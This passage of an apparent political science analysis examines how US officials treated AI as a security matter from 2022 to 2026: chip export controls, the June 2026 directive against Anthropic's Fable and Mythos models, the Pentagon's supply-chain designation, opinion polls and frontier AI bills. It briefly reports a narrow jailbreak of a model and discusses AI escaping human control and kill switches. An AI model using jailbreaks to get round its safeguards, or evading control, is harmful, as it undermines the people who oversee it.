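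The American centre fits the national reading better. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and reported that they were less secure than American ones and more likely to repeat Communist Party narratives. Even so, it kept much of its old work. Its instructions include testing for "demonstrable risks" in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* interprets the change as a new name for the same core mission. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's reasoning implies that the biology tests should help other countries too, whatever American officials call them. The word "demonstrable" matters more, because a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a future system escaping human control, has no obvious place on that list.

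### Three interpretations

One interpretation is that the summits were a failed macrosecuritization. Scientists told governments that AI might end humanity. Governments changed this to "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley and "severe" risks in Seoul, then dropped the subject in Paris. The timing fits Sears's emphasis on leaders' beliefs well. Sunak lost power in July 2024 and Joe Biden left office six months later, and their successors cared more about growth and rivalry.

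Securitization can fail only if someone attempts it. The scientists tried to make AI a security issue, but the British government made only a partial attempt. Sunak quoted the scientists' warning but did not ask other states to give anything up. Nobody knows whether those states would have refused a pause, because no host made it the subject of a summit.

Riskification describes the first two summits better than securitization does. Participants discussed capabilities that might make harm possible, and they responded with tests, thresholds and a scientific panel, the usual tools for managing a lasting danger. Castro was annoyed by how seriously this compromise took the danger, while Mowshowitz wanted it taken more seriously. The weakness of this account is that the precautions hardly bound anyone. Unlike Dutch flood policy, they were not backed by law, and a new host could change the summit's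 subject, as France did.

Others see Bletchley as a first step towards national securitization, but the case for this is weaker than the order of events makes it look. They can point to the second-day meeting without China, the renamed institutes, Britain's reason for not signing in Paris and the American directive of June 2026 on Anthropic's models. However, the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, more than a year before Bletchley, and Vance was rejecting the summit's purpose. The hosts also kept military uses off the agenda.

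A more modest version of this argument holds up. The summits helped to create public institutes with expert staff and early access to unreleased models, even though they didn't persuade governments to treat AI as a national threat. These institutes could serve a national purpose as easily as a global one, as Bigo's followers would have predicted from the meetings and the specialist agencies. Neither Parliament nor Congress had written the institutes' purpose into law, so when new ministers wanted to change it, they could do it with a press release. Campaigners who objected couldn't oppose the change in a legislative vote or use a statute to challenge it in court.

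## Did controls on chips and models bypass ordinary politics?

If security framing takes decisions about AI away from voters and legislators, the effect should be clearer in binding government measures than in the AI summits, which produced promises that companies could break without penalty. Violating American export controls can lead to criminal charges. Since 2022 the United States has used these controls to keep advanced chips from China, and in June 2026 it applied them to two AI models. The Pentagon has also shut one American developer out of its supply chain as a security risk.

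### Four tests

The Copenhagen School looks for a broken or suspended rule. Export controls are hard to judge this way because the law already lets officials skip steps that other regulators must take. Four tests help distinguish a broken rule from a permissive one.

- **Legal basis:** whether a legislature had clearly given officials the power they used.
- **Openness of reasons:** whether officials told the public what they feared and on what evidence.
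- **Outside review:** whether a court, a legislature or an independent agency could stop or change the measure.
- **Ease of reversal:** how easily somebody can undo the measure, and who that somebody is.

A measure without a legal basis is extraordinary in the strict sense. If it has a legal basis but fails the other tests, officials have broken no rule, yet citizens have almost as little say as they would without one. Reversal needs particular care because a minister who can impose and lift a restriction by letter can change her mind without giving anyone else control over the decision.

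### How Congress exempted export controls

The old statute on American export controls lapsed in 2001, and until 2018 presidents kept the rules in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year. Congress then passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of a defence bill, giving the Commerce Department permanent authority over exports of civilian technology with military uses.

Congress also exempted these controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that law, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and defend the final rule in court if someone sues. An exporter can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but can't make the more common argument that a rule is arbitrary. Congress therefore used ordinary legislation to authorize a procedure that would be exceptional almost anywhere else in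 government.

Buzan and colleagues wrote in 1998 that when a threat keeps returning, the sense of urgency becomes part of an institution, and officials no longer have to argue for it each time. Their examples were defence and, in the Netherlands, dikes. For AI, the audience was Congress, which accepted in 2018 that some technology was too dangerous to export freely. The Commerce Department has not needed to persuade it again about any particular chip or model.

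### The chip rules

The controls on AI chips began with private letters. Commerce used one on 26 August 2022 to tell Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it now needed a licence to sell its best products to China. Officials call these "is-informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chip sales to China, often before issuing a public rule, and doesn't publish them. Investors learned of the Nvidia letter five days later from a securities filing by the company.

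The public rule followed on 7 October. Commerce restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded set limits on processing power and how fast they exchange data with other chips. It also restricted the machines that make such chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip factories. Officials invited comments until December, but the whole rule was in force within two weeks.

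The Commerce Department said China was using advanced chips to develop weapons and monitor its population. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States needed to keep as large a lead as possible in such technology. The threat was therefore a rival state, and AI mattered for what it would let that state do.

Nvidia redesigned its products instead of suing. Its A800 chip matched the restricted A100 except that it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put it below the limit. In October 2023 the Commerce Department published a stricter rule that covered the A800 and replied to comments on the first rule. Companies and researchers could therefore influence the details, but only after the controls had taken effect.

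In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. It left 18 close allies almost unrestricted and continued to block China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries, including some members of the European Union, were each limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips over the following years unless they reached an agreement with Washington. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted it in secret and without proper legislative review.

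On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", and that it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. Biden's officials had used the rule to divide the world into three groups, and Congress voted on neither the rule nor the decision to rescind it.

The chip rules have a solid legal basis, and officials published their reasons, though not the intelligence behind them. The rules had little outside review, and only the executive could easily reverse them. On a strict reading, none of this was extraordinary, since nobody broke a rule. A follower of Bigo would consider it a good example of security as routine, in which engineers and licensing officers determine an industry's future by setting numerical limits.

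### Putting a price on the threat

In April 2025 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia another letter restricting the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed for China under the earlier limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July, after its chief executive Jensen Huang had met Trump, the government said it would grant licences after all. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had negotiated it down.

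The payment had a much weaker legal basis than the controls. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. A company that needs a licence has little freedom to decline, although supporters called the arrangement voluntary.

Trump went further on 8 December, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China for a 25 percent share. The same day, federal prosecutors in Texas said they had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The following month, Commerce published a rule under which it would consider H200 sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule required testing in the United States and limited the computing power going to China to half of what American customers bought. Trump collected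 the 25 percent through an import duty, since the chips come from Taiwan and would pass through the United States for testing. He imposed the duty under a 1962 law that lets a president tax imports that threaten national security.

A threat to survival is supposed to take priority over everything else. If the H200 could help China destroy the United States, a payment of a quarter of the price would not compensate for that risk, because it would not make the chip any less useful to an army. If the sale is safe, the government has no security reason to require the payment.

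Trump's officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei, China's main chip designer, of customers. That is also a security argument, and it might be correct, but it would explain only why the government allowed the sales, not why it charged for them. The simplest interpretation is that these officials saw Chinese AI as a serious competitive problem to weigh against revenue and trade, not as a threat to survival. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, the officials had moved from threat language to the trade-offs of ordinary politics.

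But the president and a chief executive settled the trade-offs over the chips between themselves, without the open debate that Wæver wanted from desecuritization. The government made a similar exchange with Beijing. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, it suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of companies already on it. China suspended its own controls on rare earths under the same truce.

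Officials remained slow to add restrictions in 2026. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the Commerce Department had not added any names to the blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The department was nevertheless asking Congress to increase funding for export control enforcement from $122 million to $301 million, while the president was deciding which controls to trade away.

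### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, appeared mild. In it, he praised his government for cutting regulation, then told several agencies to prepare for models with strong hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to show these models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners.

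Developers had already won concessions. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. People were bargaining over the measure before it was final, as they do over most regulation, but only those who had seen the draft could take part.

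Trump also wrote that the section on frontier models did not authorize a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model, and that the order gave no one a right to enforce it in court.

Much of the order is riskification in Corry's sense. Officials were to test for dangerous abilities, set a threshold and coordinate the repair of software flaws, all before any particular attack. But the threshold, the most important number, was secret. Voters couldn't tell whether it was set at a sensible level, though a developer might learn from officials whether its model crossed it.

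### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. It is a version of the company's more restricted Mythos 5 model with safeguards that block help with hacking and other dangerous tasks. Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

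The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check the nationality of every Fable user in that time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, although the measure was aimed at foreigners. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, describes the measure as the first export control to target specific AI models.

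Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Lutnick's letter had not explained the danger in any detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, and said they had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow one, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

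Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out an open and fair procedure "grounded in technical facts". That is close to the power aviation regulators used against the 737 MAX. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government published no evidence against which to check its account of the jailbreak.

Lutnick did name a threat. Reuters saw a copy of the letter and reported, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that he was worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. The full text became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that even then, outsiders could not tell which military uses he had in mind.

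On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that more than a hundred companies and some government agencies regained access. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what the company had changed, particularly about access by foreigners, the stated reason for the order.

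### Whether using a model exports it

The legal basis for the directive depends on whether a company exports technology when a person in Toronto types a question into Fable and reads the reply. Under the export regulations, a company exports a technology if it sends it abroad or "releases" it to a foreigner in the United States. Handing over source code, the human-readable instructions behind a program, would count, and handing over a model's weights probably would too.

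The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a model doesn't release technology by answering a question, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Companies have relied on those opinions since. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

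Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival laboratory puts a huge number of questions to a model and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has often accused Chinese companies of doing this. On this argument, enough access to a model gives away the technology itself. But the regulations don't count sharing a program's machine-readable form with a foreigner as a release, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. According to the essay, there is no good reason to treat distillation more strictly.

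The order's scope was also a problem. Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries but applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave officials reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but it found no precedent for a worldwide rule based on that worry.

Lutnick also cited the part of the 2018 act that covers emerging technologies. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked him about this on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains twelve questions, including whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that this part of the act requires. The members also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether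 officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would have to happen before they lifted the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, answered one of these points at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global, he said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications alongside Commerce, but Commerce can decide alone, by letter, that a company needs a licence in the first place, so the larger decision gets less scrutiny.

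Legion, a litigation-software start-up with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority, one of the few arguments that the 2018 act leaves open. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the controls ended before any judge had ruled on whether they were lawful.

The June directive comes close to an extraordinary measure in the strict sense, but its legal basis is doubtful rather than clearly absent. It was less open than the chip rules and received less prior review. Its quick reversal is less reassuring than it looks, because the official who imposed the order also lifted it, on terms the public could not read.

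The episode also lacked a proper securitizing move. Lutnick wrote to one company and made no speech asking anyone to accept that the models threatened the country's survival. The company obeyed because it faced criminal penalties, and obedience under threat isn't the acceptance Buzan and colleagues had in mind. The episode better fits Bigo's idea of security without a declaration.

### What replaced the directive

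No general rule took its place. Kessler told the House committee in July that the June executive order was the current framework and that he expected more rules on releases. He also said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

A Democratic member, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next company come forward if the framework was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Trump had written on 2 June that his order created no mandatory licence, but six weeks later Kessler told Congress that companies that stayed outside the voluntary scheme might face a mandatory one under a different law.

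On 26 June, when the agencies still had more than a month to design the voluntary framework, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had given the government the partners' names, and it called the limited release a short-term step towards wider release. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the beginning of a regime in which the government controls the release of frontier models.

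Members of both parties disliked how this regime had come about. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, wondered whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Their questions brought out facts Commerce had not volunteered, but only after the controls had ended. Just Security suggests that Commerce may have had little choice but to write private letters, because the administration had rejected broader safety rules. A government that refuses to regulate in advance still has to respond when a model alarms officials, and it may have only emergency powers to do so.

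### A company as the threat

The Pentagon had a different dispute with Anthropic, over limits on how the government could use its Claude models. The armed forces and intelligence agencies had used them since 2024 under contracts that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

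The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude as either too dangerous to use or too important to do without.

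Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted that its selfishness was "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence.

These posts make a much fuller securitizing move than Lutnick's letter. They name a threat, a referent object (the lives of American troops and the country's security), and an immediate remedy. The threat they name is an American company, whose offence was to set conditions on how the military could use its AI.

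The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on two laws about tampering with military computer systems, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. One of the laws restricts court review when the government limits what it discloses about a decision, although Lawfare identified several ways around this restriction. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

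### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The government's whole case for such a risk was a four-page memorandum, dated after the president's post and Hegseth's.

The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from this claim. Anthropic had shown, with evidence no one contradicted, that once it delivers a model to the Pentagon, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what users type. The government's remaining concern was that it didn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized it in the press.

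Lin also compared the alleged danger with how officials behaved. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the memorandum told Anthropic in an email about their contract that "we are very close here". In April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. By June, RUSI notes, Trump was saying that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat.

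She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing without showing any urgency that would justify doing so. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Officials conceded that they had made procedural errors. The law allows a designation only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the record described none that officials had considered.

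Lin didn't have to make Hansen's leap of faith, because the lawsuit forced the government to produce its record, and the record was thin.

### The appeal ruling

The other challenge, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., went differently. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge. They were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

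On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its information systems (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). He thought it was Hegseth's job to weigh the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

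The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the courts applied different laws and reviewed different measures. The appeals court applied a 2018 law that covers manipulation of a system by any person, whereas the law at issue in the California case requires an adversary. The measure that survived on appeal, removing Claude from the department's own systems and from contractors' work on them, was narrower and had the clearest legal basis. Lin had also ruled on the president's government-wide ban and on Hegseth's boycott, which no statute supported.

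On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not ruled by mid-November.

The court accepted briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic theologians. Nobody could have filed such a brief about the chip deals, because there was no court case over them. Yet the judges could decide only whether Hegseth had acted lawfully, not whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, which was the question that started the dispute.

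### Which measures were extraordinary

| Measure | Legal basis | Reasons | Outside review | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rules, 2022–2023 | Clear | Published | Little | The executive |
| Payments for chip licences, 2025 | Doubtful | Little explanation | Almost none | The executive |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Clear | Published, with a secret threshold | Little | The president |
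| Directive on Fable and Mythos | Doubtful | Secret until a leak | None beforehand | The commerce secretary |
| Government-wide ban and boycott of Anthropic | Unlawful, according to the California court | Public but thin | Strong | A court |
| Supply-chain designation under the 2018 law | Upheld 2–1 | Mostly undisclosed until Anthropic sued | Strong | The Pentagon or a court |

The ban and the boycott were extraordinary in the theory's sense, since a court found that officials had broken the rules that bound them. The June directive probably was too, though no judge will test it unless Commerce tries again. The chip rules and the executive order were not, because Congress had already allowed the executive to act with little scrutiny. Anyone applying Buzan and colleagues strictly would therefore have to count the largest intervention in the AI industry as ordinary politics.

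That result depends as much on the definition as on the controls. Of the two measures that broke rules, one lasted 18 days and the other ended up in court. The chip controls broke none and have shaped the industry for four years. Citizens who worry about losing influence over AI have more reason to look at what the 2018 act permits than at the occasional cases where officials exceed it.

Officials also kept bargaining over the use of the powers they had claimed. They gave up chip controls for a share of revenue, lifted the June directive in return for commitments that they didn't publish, and were still negotiating a contract with a company they had just called a danger to the nation. These decisions fell between those of Schmitt's sovereign, who decides without bargaining, and those of a legislature, which bargains in public. The government negotiated them in private and used its emergency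 powers as leverage.

The threat differed from case to case. For the chip controls it was China. In the June directive it was formally the intelligence services of hostile states, though a flaw in an AI model seems to have caused the alarm. For the Pentagon it was a company that wanted a say in how the military used its product. Only the executive order came close to treating AI itself as the danger, and the concern was hacking by people with access to AI. None of the officials involved justified a control by citing the danger that dominated the 2023 warning, a system that escapes human control and threatens everyone.

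## Has public contest over AI shrunk or grown?

American officials settled most of their disputes over chips and models in private, while many more people began to argue about AI in public. By the end of 2026, AI had become an issue in congressional races, and members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Hagmann, Hegemann and Neal would call this politicization, because the controversy has grown and more people have joined it. But people argue about AI for many reasons, and claims about survival may explain only some of the growth. Experiments can isolate the effect of those claims, but only on a small scale.

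### Extinction headlines and everyday worries

Critics of the Bletchley summit feared that talk of extinction would distract people from AI's existing harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups saw different content in similar prose.

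The table shows how the extinction headlines affected people's ratings. "Not significant" means that the result could easily be due to chance after correction for multiple tests.

| Belief | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10 scale) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |
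| Immediate harms are likely (1–10 scale) | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. Only the fall of 0.42 in May suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June study. The June figures are consistent with a fall of at most roughly 0.2 points out of ten. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

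The experiments measured what people believed just after reading a few headlines, but not what they would let a government do in response. To test this, researchers could describe a specific power, such as letting an official shut down a model without a court order, and compare support among people who had and hadn't read a warning. This would measure only what Roe calls moral support, since survey participants can't pass a law.

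Hoes and Gilardi's study of individual readers also cannot settle what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their results leave open how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A reader can worry about one danger without worrying less about another, but an institute has to divide its budget between them. British ministers dropped bias from the work of their AI institute and kept loss of control, though the public may have been as worried about bias as before.

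Extinction warnings may also do less to mobilise people than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on these warnings have not produced lasting engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and have no experience of extinction to compare with their own lives. In their message tests, concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

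### Arguments from the race with China

Politicians can also use a security claim to argue against government action. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies present safety rules as a handicap in a contest between nations. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This departs from the usual Copenhagen account, in which the speaker invokes a threat to win emergency powers for the government. The effect on democratic choice could be similar, since voters who want stricter rules have to answer the charge that they are helping China.

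Recent surveys don't show directly whether this argument works. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge packages of rules with randomly varied features, to find out which features matter to them. On average, respondents in seven countries preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI, where a race argument ought to be most persuasive. But the experiment varied only the rules, and warnings about China might have changed the answers.

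*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, found that respondents who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps people who think AI is dangerous want their own side to have it, as Sears's "national" narrative would predict, or perhaps those who expect AI to be powerful see both its risks and its military value. The seven-country study found that people who see AI as a high risk are also more supportive of regulation. Fear of AI may therefore increase support for both regulation and military use, and politicians who spread it can't be sure which effect they will get.

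### Worry without priority

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). The following month, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent of adults, including majorities in both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

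These views are not new. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent held this view in February, and a YouGov poll (2026) found that 71 percent did in early May. In a later YouGov poll that spring, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans agreed. Pollsters word the question differently, so small changes mean little, but there is no sign that public alarm surged between February and October as activity in Congress did.

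Answers about extinction depend heavily on the question. In another YouGov survey, 41 percent of respondents were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84 percent who were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 83 percent about privacy. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely. That is far below Quinnipiac's 73 percent, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

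In the same poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI. Only about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction listed it, hardly more than among voters in general. Buzan and colleagues expect a threat to survival to come before everything else. By that standard, very few American voters had accepted AI as an existential threat, even among those who said it was likely to cause extinction.

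Concern also falls well short of consent to extraordinary measures. None of these questions was about whether people would give up a court hearing, a vote or a published explanation to be safer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll that comes closer, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But a president could do that by signing a bill or by issuing a secret order, and someone who wants AI to slow down may simply want an ordinary rule, like a lower speed limit outside a school.

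### What the midterms were about

*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties in the campaign for the November midterms talked about AI mainly in terms of job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Polls help to explain this focus. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the same poll, 65 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found less opposition, at 49 percent, but only 21 percent were in favour and 30 percent were neutral.

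Few of these disputes are over claims about human survival. ChatGPT and its successors put AI into schools, offices and phones, which alone would have started many of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly argues that ChatGPT attracted investment in AI, which then made people more worried about where AI was heading. This is a simpler explanation than the one critics sometimes give, that talk of extinction attracted the investment.

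Campaign spending was more closely connected to the security claims. Investors and executives, including Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent tens of millions of dollars to elect candidates who favoured light regulation, and groups that wanted stronger safety rules spent against them. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly and the safety groups did well, although AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a group that backed Democrats would have looked successful whatever voters thought about AI.

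### What moved Congress

Claims about survival had more influence on legislators than on the campaign. In September, Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" and asked whether Congress was asleep at the wheel. He wanted legislation that would require independent monitors inside AI companies. Two days later, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The next day, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced a similar effort in the House.

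All of them used urgency to demand a vote. This counts against the prediction that an emergency persuades people to stop deliberating and leave decisions to whoever can act fastest. But legislators have an interest in calling for votes, since their power is to pass laws. A president who felt the same urgency might have issued an executive order.

Demonstrated AI abilities seem to have moved members of Congress more than warnings did. The extinction statement had been public since May 2023, but Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos persuaded her to support a frontier AI bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On 23 July, two other members from different parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful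 systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

The effects of the warnings and the incidents are hard to separate. Years of talk about losing control may have kept members from treating a model that broke into a company's network as one more cybersecurity problem, and the break-ins may have stopped them from treating loss of control as science fiction. Companies were also pushing for legislation. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’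 approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this draft was weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill and could make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Companies that join in an alarm may therefore also be trying to shape the response to it.

### Three proposals

By early December, three proposals had gone further than earlier bills. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs had drafted the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

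| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limits on growth in capabilities | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

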